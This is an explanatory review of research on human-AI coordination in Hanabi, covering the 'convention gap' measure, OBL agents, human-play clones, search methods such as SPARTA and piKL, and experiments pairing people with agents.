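A low Hanabi score does not show which hints the two players misread. Nor do scores show whether people and trained agents, who mostly play separately, have settled on the same conventions. Early studies paired people with agents and recorded the scores and the people's opinions. In 2026, researchers proposed a measure for any players, human or artificial, that compares how often their plays fail with how often those plays would be expected to fail if hints meant only what they literally state.

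### What people thought of their partners

In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) expected people to prefer an agent trained to cooperate with strangers. They asked 29 adults to play with SmartBot, the hand-written program, and with an Other-Play agent that had also learned to predict its own cards. After a practice game, each person played three games with each partner, without knowing which was which.

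The scores with the two partners did not differ significantly (p = 0.709), but people's opinions of them did. People preferred SmartBot, trusted it more, understood it better and thought it was the better player. They disagreed only about which partner took more mental effort, and comments suggested that some found the Other-Play agent took little effort because they had given up cooperating with it. One person complained after several wasted hints: "I gave him information and he just throws it away."

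Three participants reached 24 points with the Other-Play agent, yet all three gave the strongest possible answer in favour of SmartBot. One of them had scored 70 points over three games with the Other-Play agent and 35 with SmartBot. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where most of the researchers worked, also reported that people felt negatively about the agent even when the team did well.

The 19 self-described experienced players rated the Other-Play agent much more harshly than the 10 novices did, while the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. More experienced players also tended to score higher with SmartBot, but not clearly so with the Other-Play agent, perhaps because its unfamiliar play made their knowledge of conventions less useful. Siu and colleagues point out that human players also differ from the partners Other-Play assumes, because they usually agree on conventions before a game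 and discuss the game afterwards.

The result on scores is weaker than the one on preferences. Participants were few, the decks varied, and one person's totals with the two partners differed by 57 points, so the study could have missed a moderate difference in score.

Two years earlier, in *Implicit Communication of Actionable Information in Human-AI Teams*, Claire Liang and colleagues (2019) had compared an agent whose hints implied more than they stated with one that chose hints by a measure of uncertainty. In 246 completed surveys, 41 per cent of people paired with the first agent thought it was human, compared with 24 per cent of those paired with the second. According to Siu and colleagues, this was the only significant survey result the paper reported. A partner can evidently seem more human without people liking or trusting it more.

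Asking people which teammates they prefer is also slow. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) is an attempt to predict these preferences while training agents, without human participants. But preferences, like scores, do not show which conventions caused the problems.

### Measuring how far play departs from literal content

Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, a preprint, propose a way to locate conventions one play at a time. Each time a player plays a card, a program works out how likely the card was to fail, given the literal content of every hint so far and the cards the player could see. It ignores any reason the partner might have had for giving a hint. The convention gap over N plays is

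(p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / N − (failed plays) / N

where pᵢ is the literal failure probability of play i. A positive gap means that plays failed less often than the literal content predicts. The gap is in percentage points.

In their worked example, hints have established that a card is red or blue and that its rank is 2, 3, 4 or 5. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack 3. The player can also see one copy each of the red 2, red 3, red 4 and blue 3 in the partner's hand and the discard pile. The program counts the copies that remain out of sight:

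| Possible card | Unseen copies | Playable now |
|---|---|---|
| red 2 | 1 | yes |
| red 3 | 1 | no |
| red 4 | 1 | no |
| red 5 | 1 | no |
| blue 2 | 1 | no |
| blue 3 | 0 | no |
| blue 4 | 2 | yes |
| blue 5 | 1 | no |

Three of the eight unseen copies are playable, so the literal failure probability is 5/8, or 62.5 per cent. If a team made 100 such plays and ten failed, its gap on them would be +52.5 points.

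The example assumes that the player has no hints about their other cards. With such hints, the program has to count complete hands, because a second card that must be a blue 4 leaves one fewer blue 4 that the first could be.

The measure can be applied to Cat and Dog if a wrong guess counts as a failure. A light has no literal content, so any guess based on it has a literal failure probability of 50 per cent. The gap is +50 if Alice and Bob share a code, because Bob never fails, and −50 if they hold opposite codes, because he always fails. A population with equal numbers of both kinds of pair has a gap of zero, although every Alice in it is signalling. The gap is also zero if Alice removes the wall, because Bob then knows the animal and both the predicted and actual failure rates are zero. A gap of zero can therefore come from either safe play or gains and losses that cancel out.

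### When the gap should be zero

Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap approaches zero over many games if three conditions hold:

1. Every order of the deck is equally likely.
2. The partner's choices depend on the hidden cards only through the literal content that those choices produce.
3. The player acts only on the record of the game, with no outside information about the cards.

The proof rests on Bayes' rule. For any deck order that fits what the player has seen,

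P(deck | record) ∝ P(record | deck) × P(deck)

The first condition makes P(deck) the same for every order. The other two make P(record | deck) the same for every order that fits the record. These orders are therefore equally likely, so the program gets the true probability of failure by counting them.

A partner meets the second condition by picking one of the player's cards at random and naming its colour or rank. Choosing at random among all legal hints does not quite meet it. A hint must point to at least one card, so a hand with few colours and ranks allows fewer hints, and each is more likely to be chosen. The hint therefore reveals a little about the whole hand. In simulations, partners that chose among all legal hints produced gaps of 0.1 to 0.5 points. Partners that met all three conditions produced a gap of −0.01 over about two million plays, as the proof predicts.

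If the deck is fair and the player has no outside information, a nonzero gap means that the partner's choices conveyed something beyond the literal content of the hints, but it doesn't establish that the two shared a convention. A partner who prefers to point out playable cards also produces a positive gap, which reached +15.5 in a simulation where the other player always played the hinted card. The player might also have picked up the partner's habits during play. Between people, a long pause or a chat message can convey information missing from the record of moves.

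### People, programs and mixed pairs

Fukushima and colleagues calculated the gap for three kinds of two-player team and for self-play between OBL agents at five levels. Only agents at the first level learn to read past actions literally. OBL's developers released the fifth level without publishing results for it.

| Players | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Convention gap |
|---|---|---|---|
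| Human pairs | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.2 |
| People with AI partners (people's plays only) | 39.1% | 22.7% | +16.4 |
| Rule-based AI pairs | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 |
| OBL level 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | +1.6 |
| OBL level 2 | 15.4% | 3.0% | +12.4 |
| OBL level 3 | 19.1% | 2.2% | +16.9 |
| OBL level 4 | 22.3% | 2.5% | +19.9 |
| OBL level 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | +21.7 |

(The gaps come from unrounded figures.)

The human pairs completed 425 games on Hanab Live, where the H-Group plays. Their plays usually succeeded even when they looked reckless, and only 11 per cent failed where the literal failure probability was between 70 and 80 per cent. The cards people chose failed 5.3 per cent of the time, whereas the cards that looked safest on the same turns would have failed 15.6 per cent of the time.

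They were more likely to play a card soon after a hint about it, but they were not just playing the most recently hinted card. That rule would have failed 26.7 per cent of the time.

Casual players, who have not learned the H-Group's system, would probably have a smaller gap. Within this community, the gap depended little on how well partners knew each other. In a later preprint on the same games, Fukushima and Puphal find a gap of +22.1 for pairs who played only one game together and whose members each had at most two games in the collection, compared with +26.6 for pairs with five or more games together.

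The result for the rule-based programs is weak evidence about artificial agents in general. Almost 82 per cent of their plays were certain to succeed, so the gap on those plays is exactly zero. Four of the seven programs made only such plays. The slightly negative average comes from a program called Flawed, which plays cards with as little as a 25 per cent chance of success and gives hints at random.

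The OBL agents show that artificial pairs can have a large gap. As the level rises, the agents play cards that look riskier, yet they fail less often than level 1 agents. Their gap grows even though they never train with people or on records of human games.

### The same people with different partners

The games between people and AI partners come from an experiment by Markus Eger and colleagues (2017), described in *An Intentional AI for Hanabi*. They based the hints on Grice's account of conversation. The experiment drew one of three programs at random for each game:

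- Outer gives hints that add information the person lacks.
- Intentional chooses each hint for the action it is meant to prompt.
- Full chooses hints in the same way and also treats the hints it receives as instructions to play or discard.

| Partner | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Convention gap | Failures when people played right after a hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 38.5% | 14.4% | +24.1 | 7.6% |
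| Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% | +20.2 | 8.3% |
| Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% | +6.2 | 30.8% |

People took similar risks with all three partners, but those risks succeeded far less often with Outer. Its hints ruled out more possibilities across the whole hand than the other two partners' hints did, but only 43.5 per cent of the cards it pointed to were playable, compared with 57.4 per cent for Full and 59.3 per cent for Intentional. People seem to have read Outer's hints as suggestions to play those cards, though they often were not.

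Two of the 228 participants made more than half the plays, which could have distorted these averages. But the difference also appears when each participant has equal weight. All 22 people who played at least three games with both Full and Outer had a larger gap with Full, and 20 of 21 had a larger gap with Intentional than with Outer. Because the experiment assigned partners at random, the programs probably caused most of the difference. It is unclear from the data whether Full or Intentional has the larger effect.

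Full's own plays had a gap of +16.9, which is evidence that people's hints, too, conveyed more than their literal content. Intentional and Outer almost never played a card unless it was certain to succeed, so they could not benefit from this extra information. They also almost never lost a life, while 15.4 per cent of Full's plays failed, so a larger gap does not necessarily mean better play.

People's riskiest plays, of cards that no hint had pointed to, failed 84.3 per cent of the time with these partners, compared with a predicted 72.2 per cent. In human pairs, such plays failed only 22.3 per cent of the time, compared with a predicted 68.5 per cent. The partners may explain this difference, though the players and websites also differed. If a partner prefers to point out playable cards, the cards it leaves out are less likely to be playable than the literal count suggests, unless the two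 players share a rule for using them.

Pairing different levels of OBL produces a similar misunderstanding. Fukushima and Puphal had level 5 play with level 1, whose hints are much less reliable as signals to play. When level 5 played a card immediately after a colour hint about it, the play failed 13.3 per cent of the time, compared with about 1 per cent when level 5 was paired with a copy of itself. The mixed pair averaged 19.33 points, less than the 21.09 that level 1 scored with a copy of itself. Levels 2 to 5 played much better with each other, probably because each one's conventions build on those of the level below.

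### Which conventions people and agents share

Fukushima and Puphal grouped plays by what happened just before them. The table gives the share of plays in each situation and the gap on those plays. The last two rows overlap with the others.

| Situation | Human pairs: share | Human pairs: gap | OBL level 5: share | OBL level 5: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A colour hint has just touched the card | 29.0% | +40.9 | 40.4% | +40.3 |
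| A rank hint has just touched the card | 24.5% | +20.1 | 24.3% | +11.9 |
| A hint touched the card earlier | 41.1% | +16.8 | 33.7% | +6.4 |
| No hint has touched the card, and it is the newest | 2.9% | +48.8 | 0.8% | +23.5 |
| No hint has touched the card, and it is older | 2.5% | +43.2 | 0.7% | +18.3 |
| A colour hint has just touched another card | 2.6% | +61.3 | 0.3% | +13.7 |
| A rank hint has just touched another card | 1.3% | +41.1 | 0.2% | +10.3 |

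The top row shows close agreement. A hint of "red" does not reveal a card's rank, so playing the card immediately looks risky. Based on the literal content of the hints, level 5's plays had a 41.1 per cent chance of failing, but only 0.8 per cent failed. The agents had learned that a colour hint usually means the card is playable. This situation accounts for about three quarters of level 5's total gap.

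Human players follow much the same rule, although they learned it from each other and the agents learned it from simulated play. The rule may be easy to reach by reasoning about a partner's intent, but it is still a convention, since the best Other-Play agent mostly used colour hints differently, to mark cards worth keeping.

Most of the similarity between people and OBL agents appears by level 2. Across the situations where both use conventions, the human gap and the agents' gap differed by an average of 15.9 points at level 1 and 4.1 at level 2. People were not significantly closer to level 5 agents than to level 2 agents.

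Level 5's colour convention also holds when the agent delays playing the card. When the agent knew only a card's colour and did something else first, its gap when it later played the card was about +62, slightly larger than in the most common cases of immediate play. The hint kept its meaning, and may have been reinforced because the partner did not warn against the card in the meantime.

### Hints that point to a different card

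People and agents differ most in their use of hints that touch one card but prompt the player to play another, as in the finesse. Human pairs made 193 plays of a card that no hint had touched, each immediately after a colour hint about another card. Based on the literal meaning of the hints alone, 69.6 per cent of these plays would be expected to fail, but only 5.7 per cent did. The Level 5 agent rarely made such plays and gained little when it did.

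Fukushima and Puphal found the same pattern in a second set of games, which the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) collected and published as part of a benchmark for playing Hanabi with people. In these games, the gap after a colour hint about another card was +48.9. The two sets share no games, but both come from the same website, so the second set is good evidence about this community but not about Hanabi players elsewhere.

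One possible explanation is that OBL has no way to begin such a convention. Each level assumes that past hints came from the level below. If that level never used a hint about one card to indicate another, the next level has no reason to read a hint that way. Adding levels would then not help, because none would introduce the new meaning. Fukushima and Puphal offer this as an interpretation and have not tested it by changing how the agents train.

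To test whether people were simply reasoning more steps ahead, they tried to describe human play as a mixture of the five levels. No mixture could reproduce it, because in 16 of the 20 finer categories people had a larger gap than every level. People who have learned the finesse can also follow it without repeating the reasoning behind it during a game.

These plays are striking but rare. Their frequency times their gap is only about 2 of the 26 points in the human total. Cards that hints touched on an earlier turn matter more for the totals, contributing about 7 points for people and 2 for level 5. That category is broad, though, and the two populations may be playing different kinds of card within it.

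People also rely on conventions for more of the game. Both populations have their largest gap around the middle, at +39.2 for people and +36.7 for level 5. But people have a gap of +18.3 in the first five turns, compared with +6.8 for level 5, and their gap is also larger from turn 40 onwards. Level 5 also begins with its conventions fixed, so having learned a system before the game doesn't explain the difference by itself. People's particular conventions may just be more useful at the beginning and end.

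Level 5 nevertheless averaged more points, 24.16 compared with 18.52 for the human games. The human average was 20.3 under partial scoring, so lost games explain only part of the difference. A large gap means that a player succeeds on plays that look risky, but a player can also do well by avoiding those plays, discarding wisely, or giving enough hints to identify the cards.

### Blocking a convention

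A convention that contributes a lot to the gap may contribute little to the score. To test this, Fukushima and Puphal blocked level 5 from making a certain kind of play. Whenever the agent was about to make one, their program instead took the next best action according to the same network. The games with blocked plays used the same decks as the normal games.

Blocking any common play is likely to lower the score, whatever the play means, so the researchers also blocked plays at random, equally often. Blocking the category that contributed most to the gap lowered the score by 0.39 points, while random blocking lowered it by 0.27. The 0.12-point difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

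Blocking several conventions had a much larger effect:

| What the program blocked | Lost points |
|---|---|
| Eight categories, one at a time (sum of the separate losses) | 0.77 |
| The same eight categories together | 1.84 |

When only one category is unavailable, the agents can often use the information in another way. In another experiment, the program stopped level 5 from playing a card immediately after a colour hint, and the agent often played it on a later turn instead. The score fell by 2.03 points, and the gap on cards with earlier hints almost tripled. Forbidding the agent to play any card it knew only by a colour hint removed this alternative and lowered the score by 5.77 points.

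It is therefore misleading to judge a convention only by how often it seems to help, or by what happens when it alone is missing. These losses apply to agents that cannot adjust to the block. Agents retrained without the blocked plays might recover some of the points.

No equivalent experiment exists for the finesse, because level 5 uses such plays too rarely to block. No one has measured the finesse's value to human teams either.

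### What an imitation of human play loses

Testing every agent with people is expensive, so developers often use a human proxy, a model that imitates people. Fukushima and Puphal checked whether such a proxy keeps people's conventions. They used supervised learning to train one network on about 1,700 human games from the benchmark and another on a similar number of games played by level 5. Each network learned to predict the recorded player's next action.

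Neither copy could play properly with itself. The human clone scored zero in every game and the level 5 clone in 97 per cent of them. The researchers therefore paired each one with the original level 5 agent and measured only the clone's plays:

| Situation | Human pairs | Human clone |
|---|---|---|
| A colour hint has just touched another card | +61.3 | −5.7 |
| A rank hint has just touched another card | +41.1 | −8.1 |
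| No hint has touched the card, and it is the newest | +48.8 | −32.0 |
| No hint has touched the card, and it is older | +43.2 | −17.6 |

The clone learned the common convention. Its gap was +59.9 when a colour hint had just touched its newest card, compared with +56.8 for level 5 in the same category. But when it played its newest card without any hint about that card, it failed 95.5 per cent of the time, so it had copied the action without learning when people use it.

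A network has few examples of rare plays to learn from, which probably explains much of the loss. The level 5 clone resembled its original more closely as the number of games rose from 1,858 to 20,000, so a larger collection of human games might preserve the finesse.

The choice of partner also complicates the result. Level 5 does not normally use a hint about one card to indicate another, so a person who read its hints as finesses would misplay cards too. The level 5 clone did not have the same difficulty with its newest unhinted cards, where its gap was +2.6. But it had never learned the human convention, so we cannot infer from this comparison how an expert person would have done with that partner.

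The human proxies in the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* were trained on 147,621 games, far more than these small clones were, and then improved through a form of self-play. Fukushima and Puphal did not test those proxies. If the proxies have also lost the finesse, an agent that does well with them could still misinterpret the moves of the players whose games they learned from.

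## Can an agent start from human conventions and improve on them by search?

People usually coordinate by starting from something they share and changing it a little at a time. Developers can build an agent the same way, by giving it a human convention, taken from recorded games or a written system, and then letting it search for better moves. Its human partners may misread the improved moves if they are still following the original convention.

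### Picking out a convention from a few observations

*Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) considers an agent about to join a group with a settled convention. The agent can practise in a simulator and has a few observations of the group, each recording a situation and what one member did in it. These are too few to copy a whole policy from, but the group is presumably in some equilibrium, which rules out most of the policies that fit the observations.

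Suppose an agent has watched a Cat and Dog team only once, when Alice turned the light on for a cat. Imitation alone doesn't show the agent what Alice does for a dog or how Bob guesses. If the agent also knows that the team always scores 10, it can work out the rest, because only one code fits.

Larger games have too many equilibria to check one by one, so Lerer and Peysakhovich use the observations to steer self-play. In their method, observationally augmented self-play (OSP), each player i learns to maximise

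average reward + λ × Σ log πᵢ(a | s)

Here πᵢ(a | s) is the probability that the player's policy gives action a in situation s. The sum runs over the observations of that player's role, and λ sets their weight.

A small change in the agent's starting policy can change which code the team learns. In the simplified game where Alice only uses the light and Bob only guesses, the sign of a + b at the start decides the code. Suppose Alice initially turns the light on for 45 per cent of cats and 55 per cent of dogs, so a = −0.10, and Bob's leaning is b = 0.04. The sum is −0.06, so the team would learn "on means dog". Training on the single observation might raise Alice's 45 per cent to 60. Then a is 0.05, the sum is 0.09, and the team learns the group's code through self-play, including the parts that the agent never saw.

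Lerer and Peysakhovich prove a related result for an idealised kind of learning in which two players take turns switching to the best reply to each other's current policy. Any initial policies that would have led the players to the group's convention still do so after being changed to match the observed actions, and with the right observation, some that would not have led there now do. The proof assumes that when one player moves closer to a convention, the other's best reply never moves away from it.

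Cat and Dog does not meet this condition. If Alice starts from the opposite code and changes only her response to cats, the light stops carrying information and Bob bails out, an action that neither code uses. *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions* (2020) describes the benefit more broadly than the theorem supports, as if starting from such data could only make the desired convention more likely.

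Forcing players to take the observed actions throughout training can also backfire by creating an equilibrium that the original game did not have. In an example from Lerer and Peysakhovich, five players each choose A or B and earn a point for every other player who makes the same choice. Everyone choosing A is an equilibrium, and so is everyone choosing B. If the designer fixes one player's choice at A, the other four can settle on B, because each of them earns 3 and would earn only 1 by switching. Gradually reducing λ to zero avoids this, although a constant λ caused no visible trouble in their experiments.

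One of those experiments used a traffic game in which ten agents cross a grid and see only what is near them. Separate self-play runs settled on different sides of the road. With a few observations of each driver, OSP learned the correct side and earned nearly as much reward as agents trained together, while imitation alone did not. In a Stag Hunt, where players must take a risk to achieve a joint goal, OSP learned conventions that ordinary self-play very rarely finds.

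Each group in these experiments had one consistent convention, but records of human play usually mix several conventions and many levels of skill. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) doubt that OSP could model such varied partners from one large collection of records.

### Training with an imitation of people

With more recordings, developers can build a model of the partner. Micah Carroll and colleagues did this in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), using a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small kitchen, where they put onions in a pot, wait for the soup and serve it. Both cooks see the whole kitchen, so they have no hidden information to signal, but they still have to divide the work and avoid blocking each other in narrow passages.

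Carroll and colleagues recorded pairs of people and trained a network to imitate them, a technique called behavioural cloning. They then trained a reinforcement learning agent with this clone as its fixed partner. Agents trained by self-play scored better with their own copies, but people recruited online scored higher on average with the agent trained with the clone than with the self-play agents.

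An agent can learn to play Overcooked with people without using human recordings. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), DJ Strouse and colleagues trained an agent alongside a population of self-play agents and saved versions of them from earlier in training, so its partners varied in both habits and skill. People scored higher with this agent than with one trained alongside a model that imitated human play.

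A clone is also an unreliable guide to how people will respond to an unfamiliar move. If people never give a certain hint, the clone has seen no examples of how they respond to it, so its response depends on how the network happens to generalize. If that response helps, reinforcement learning will reward the hint, and the agent will later use it with people who find it baffling. Hu and colleagues suspected something like this in Hanabi, where their clone averaged 19.72 points with a copy of itself but 23.19 with an agent trained as its partner. They thought the second score was too high for such a weak player.

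### Searching from a blueprint

An agent can also improve on a convention during play. It starts from the agreed joint policy, called the blueprint, and checks on each turn whether another action would do better.

FireFlower, a hand-written Hanabi program by David Wu, starts from human-style conventions and improves on them by search. It tracks what hints literally establish and what the conventions imply. The search looks two moves ahead. For each legal action, the program predicts how the partner might reply and rates the resulting positions, then takes the action with the highest average rating. The rating depends on both the cards already on the table and whether what the conventions imply is true. For example, if they imply that a partner's card is playable, the position gets a much higher rating when the card is playable than when it isn't.

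In two-player tests by Bard and colleagues, FireFlower averaged 22.56 points, slightly less than SmartBot. But it got a perfect score in about 53 per cent of games, compared with about 30 per cent for SmartBot.

SPARTA, which Adam Lerer and colleagues introduced in *Improving Policies via Search in Cooperative Partially Observable Games* (2019), can start from any joint policy that a computer can simulate. On each turn, the searching player does the following:

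1. **Work out a belief.** The player considers every hand it might hold and weights each by how likely a partner following the blueprint would have been to act as it did:

   P(hand | history) ∝ P(partner's actions | hand, blueprint) × P(hand)

2. **Simulate.** For each legal action, the player samples hands from this belief, takes the action, and plays the rest of the game with everyone following the blueprint.
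3. **Choose.** The player takes the action with the highest average score.

This is local search in a strict sense, because each comparison changes one move and leaves everything after it alone. It also comes with a guarantee. Let V(h) be the average score if everyone follows the blueprint after history h, and let Q(h, a) be the average if the player first takes action a. The blueprint's own action, b, is one of the options, so the best action a* satisfies

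Q(h, a*) ≥ Q(h, b) = V(h)

Changing this move therefore cannot lower the average score. The same is true on the player's next turn, whatever has happened in the meantime, so a player who searches on every turn does at least as well as the blueprint on average. A limited number of simulations introduces some error, which shrinks with more simulations.

The argument holds only if the partner keeps following the blueprint. If both players search in this way, each wrongly assumes that the other is not searching. Both players can search with SPARTA if each also reproduces the other's calculations, but this takes far more computing. With a trained agent as the blueprint, SPARTA has reached 24.61 points in two-player Hanabi, according to the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*.

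Search can do at least as well as the blueprint and still miss the best convention. Suppose the blueprint for Cat and Dog has Alice remove the wall and Bob bail out whenever he sees only a light. Alice will still remove the wall after searching because, as in self-play, both players would have to change at once to reach a light code. This limitation can be useful with human partners, since it tends to keep the agent within the convention they know.

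### When the partner leaves the blueprint

With the same blueprint, suppose that Bob is the one searching and Alice unexpectedly turns the light on. According to the blueprint, she never does this for either animal. Bob has to calculate

P(cat | on) = (0 × ½) / (0 × ½ + 0 × ½)

which is 0 divided by 0. He has no belief to search from. In Hanabi, a person can cause the same failure with a single hint that the blueprint would never give, because every possible hand then has probability zero.

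A later method, Learned Belief Search, replaces the exact calculation with a network that predicts the hidden cards. The network trains on games in which players follow the blueprint but sometimes explore, so it can still make a prediction after a surprising move. Hu and colleagues consider this critical for play with people. But the prediction can be wrong. If Alice uses the light and the network has learned the opposite code, Bob will be confident of the wrong animal.

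A second problem is that a person may read a signal into the agent's unusual moves, a response its simulations never include. Suppose the simulations favour an odd discard because a partner following the blueprint would carry on as before. A person may instead ask why anyone would discard that card, conclude that it was a signal, and play the wrong card.

### Staying close to human play

Athul Paul Jacob and colleagues proposed a compromise, called piKL, in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2022). The agent chooses action a with probability

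P(a) ∝ π(a) × exp(Q(a) / λ)

Here π is the anchor policy, usually a clone of human play, and Q(a) is the value search assigns to action a. A large λ keeps the agent close to the anchor, while a small λ lets it follow the search. If SPARTA supplies the values, the method is called piKL-SPARTA.

Suppose a Hanabi player has three options. Most people would play a card a partner just hinted, some would give an ordinary hint, and very few would give an unusual hint that scores highest in search.

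| Action | Anchor probability | Q | Chosen with λ = 0.1 | Chosen with λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play the hinted card | 70% | 18.0 | 0.3% | 64.3% |
| Give an ordinary hint | 29% | 18.5 | 16.3% | 34.2% |
| Give an unusual hint | 1% | 19.0 | 83.4% | 1.5% |

At λ = 0.1, the agent usually gives the unusual hint to gain one extra point, while at λ = 2 it mostly plays like a person. The unusual hint becomes more likely than playing the card only when its value is higher by more than λ × ln(70/1), which is about 0.4 points at λ = 0.1 and 8.5 points at λ = 2.

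The agent still rarely makes disastrous moves when λ is large. Suppose the search shows that playing the card would probably lose the team's last life, so the value of playing it is only 8. At λ = 2, the probability of playing it falls from 64.3 to 1.2 per cent, and the agent gives the ordinary hint almost 95 per cent of the time. The agent follows human habits when the actions have similar values, but not when search finds that doing so would be much worse. This is sensible because small differences in Q depend heavily on how accurately the simulations model the partner.

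Cloned policies often blunder, so a little search can make them play more like people. According to Hu and colleagues, piKL with a suitable λ plays much better than the clone and predicts human moves as well or better. As λ gets smaller, the agent keeps scoring higher but predicts human moves less accurately.

An agent that learns by self-play needs a similar restraint throughout its training. A human starting point is not enough. The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* includes an experiment in which several two-player agents began as the same clone and then improved by self-play. Training minimised

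(1 − w) × (self-play loss) + w × (distance from the clone)

where the distance measures how much the agent's action probabilities differ from the clone's. The agents differed only in the weight w. Each then played 5,000 games with a copy of itself.

| Weight w | Perfect games | Games scoring zero | Human moves predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 143 | 0 | 32.7% |
| 0.08 | 1,351 | 0 | 57.1% |
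| 0.20 | 1,821 | 0 | 63.4% |
| 0.70 | 1,166 | 113 | 66.8% |

The original clone predicted 67.4 per cent of moves, and the agent with w = 0 predicted less than half as many. That agent scored well above the clone in self-play but did badly when paired with the clone, so self-play had replaced the human conventions with others. Agents with moderate weights played many more perfect games than the agent with w = 0, so human conventions apparently helped them play well even with copies of themselves, at least under these training settings.

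### Two tests with people

Hu and colleagues built a Hanabi agent, piKL3, that uses regularisation at three stages:

1. **Model people.** They trained a clone on about 235,000 two-player games from Board Game Arena. The clone then played new games using regularised search, with λ ranging from about 1 to 10, and a second network learned from the results. This gave them a model with adjustable skill, which averaged between 21.81 and 22.66 points in self-play, compared with 19.72 for the clone.
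2. **Train a partner for the model.** The agent learns by Q-learning, but picks the action with the highest Q(h, a) + λ log π(a | h), where π is the original clone and λ is 0.1. If people give one hint half the time and another once in a thousand turns, the rare one has to be worth at least 0.62 points more.
3. **Search during play.** The agent looks for better moves with λ = 2, mainly to avoid serious mistakes in positions unlike those it trained on.

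In the first test, 56 people of varied skill each played with a human expert, with piKL3, and with a simpler agent trained to partner with the plain clone. The platform hid players' identities and disabled chat, and the agents paused before moving so that their speed would not reveal them. The table shows average scores under strict scoring.

| People tested | With a human expert | With the clone-trained agent | With piKL3 |
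|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners (17) | 9.12 | 14.82 | 14.47 |
| Intermediate players (23) | 14.57 | 19.48 | 18.52 |
| Experts (14) | 23.14 | 16.93 | 19.29 |
| Everyone, including two newcomers | 14.54 | 16.73 | 17.18 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that both agents outperformed human experts as partners for strangers, but the evidence for this is weak. The average scores with experts and with piKL3 have standard errors of about 1.5 and 1.3 points, so the 2.6-point difference between them could easily be due to chance.

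Experts were excellent partners for each other because their community has settled on a few well-known sets of conventions. But the 42 non-experts averaged only 11.7 points with experts, compared with 16.5 with piKL3. The agents had learned from Board Game Arena, where players are more varied, and most serious experts play elsewhere. Like self-play agents, human experts can evidently develop conventions that work very well within their group but badly outside it.

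In the second test, experts alternated between the two agents for up to 20 games and earned 60 cents per point. With piKL3, they averaged 22.23 points and got perfect scores in 32 per cent of games, compared with 21.21 points and 23 per cent with the clone-trained agent. Neither difference is conclusive (p = 0.097 for the average and p = 0.058 for perfect games). The researchers also could not tell which of the three stages helped, because they could not afford enough games to test them separately.

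Both averages are higher than those of experts who played with the same agents in the first test. The two groups of experts may have differed. The agents' policies did not change between games, but people may also have learned the agents' habits through repeated play.

### Writing conventions in as actions

Developers can start from a written system of conventions without any recorded games. In *Augmenting the action space with conventions to improve multi-agent cooperation in Hanabi*, Bredell, Engelbrecht and Schoeman (2024) added some of the H-Group's basic principles to the actions a Rainbow agent can choose from. Each convention has one or more steps, and the programmers specify when each step is available and which ordinary move it produces.

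One of these conventions is that when a hint touches several cards and none of them is the next card due for discarding, it refers to the newest. Suppose Bob holds two red cards and the newer one is playable:

1. The first step becomes available to Alice. If she chooses it, the program translates her choice into the ordinary hint "red".
2. Bob sees only that hint. It matches the convention, so the second step becomes available to him. If he chooses it, he plays the newest red card.

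Bob can also do something else, such as start a different convention. The agents cannot tell each other which convention they are using. They learn by reinforcement when to use each one, and keep all the ordinary moves for situations no convention covers. The finesse takes three steps, one for each player involved. OBL agents never learned to use this sort of hint, but here the programmers supply it.

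| Players | Ordinary Rainbow, self-play | With conventions, self-play | With conventions, cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20.64 | 20.65 | 17.02 |
| 3 | 18.71 | 20.32 | 18.60 |
| 4 | 18.00 | 20.09 | 18.56 |
| 5 | 15.26 | 19.05 | 17.69 |

The conventions helped most in larger teams. With five players, the agents learned about five times faster than ordinary Rainbow agents and outscored the actor-critic agents from the Hanabi Challenge after far less training. The finesse requires at least three players, which may partly explain why self-play scores did not improve in two-player games.

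Bredell and colleagues emphasise that cross-play scores rose from 2.91 points for ordinary two-player Rainbow agents to 17.02 with conventions. That comparison is doubtful. They took the 2.91 from Bard and colleagues, who included only one Rainbow agent in their cross-play test, so it presumably comes from that agent's games with actor-critic agents. Two ordinary Rainbow runs might have scored much higher together. The cross-play scores with conventions also come from the best-scoring combinations among ten runs.

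These agents share a list of conventions written for Hanabi, so they resemble two H-Group members more than two strangers. They chose conventions on about 70 per cent of turns and still lost points when paired with separately trained agents, so sharing a list did not guarantee that they used it the same way. They had particular trouble learning to discard their oldest unhinted card. Bredell and colleagues think this is because the benefit comes much later and Rainbow has no memory of earlier turns. The researchers did not test the agents with people.

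### How much human data is enough?

The main limitation of piKL3, according to its paper, is that it needs a large collection of games. The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* tests how well developers can do with much less. It provides 3,079 games by Hanab Live players who follow H-Group conventions, 1,858 with two players and 1,221 with three. Entrants train an agent and register it before it plays 1,000 games with human proxies. The organisers keep the proxies on their own server so that nobody can train against them.

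The organisers built the proxies from the full collection of 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games. They first trained clones, but these often failed, and the three-player clones scored zero in about 71 per cent of games with copies of themselves. Self-play with a penalty for deviating from the clone then reduced this to 0.27 per cent.

The table shows how agents that do not use language models scored on average when paired with the proxies. The first leaderboard also includes a language model, which led the three-player results.

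| Agent | Human games used | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|---|
| OBL level 4 | none | 21.04 | not tested |
| Partner trained with a clone | 1,000 | 19.41 | 11.89 |
| Partner trained with a varied population | none | 14.01 | 11.55 |
| Other-Play | none | 13.91 | 12.87 |
| Clone improved by regularised self-play | 1,000 | 12.76 | 14.03 |
| Ordinary self-play | none | 10.16 | 6.34 |
| Clone | 1,000 | 2.12 | 3.31 |
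| Partner trained with a clone | full collection | 22.59 | 18.80 |

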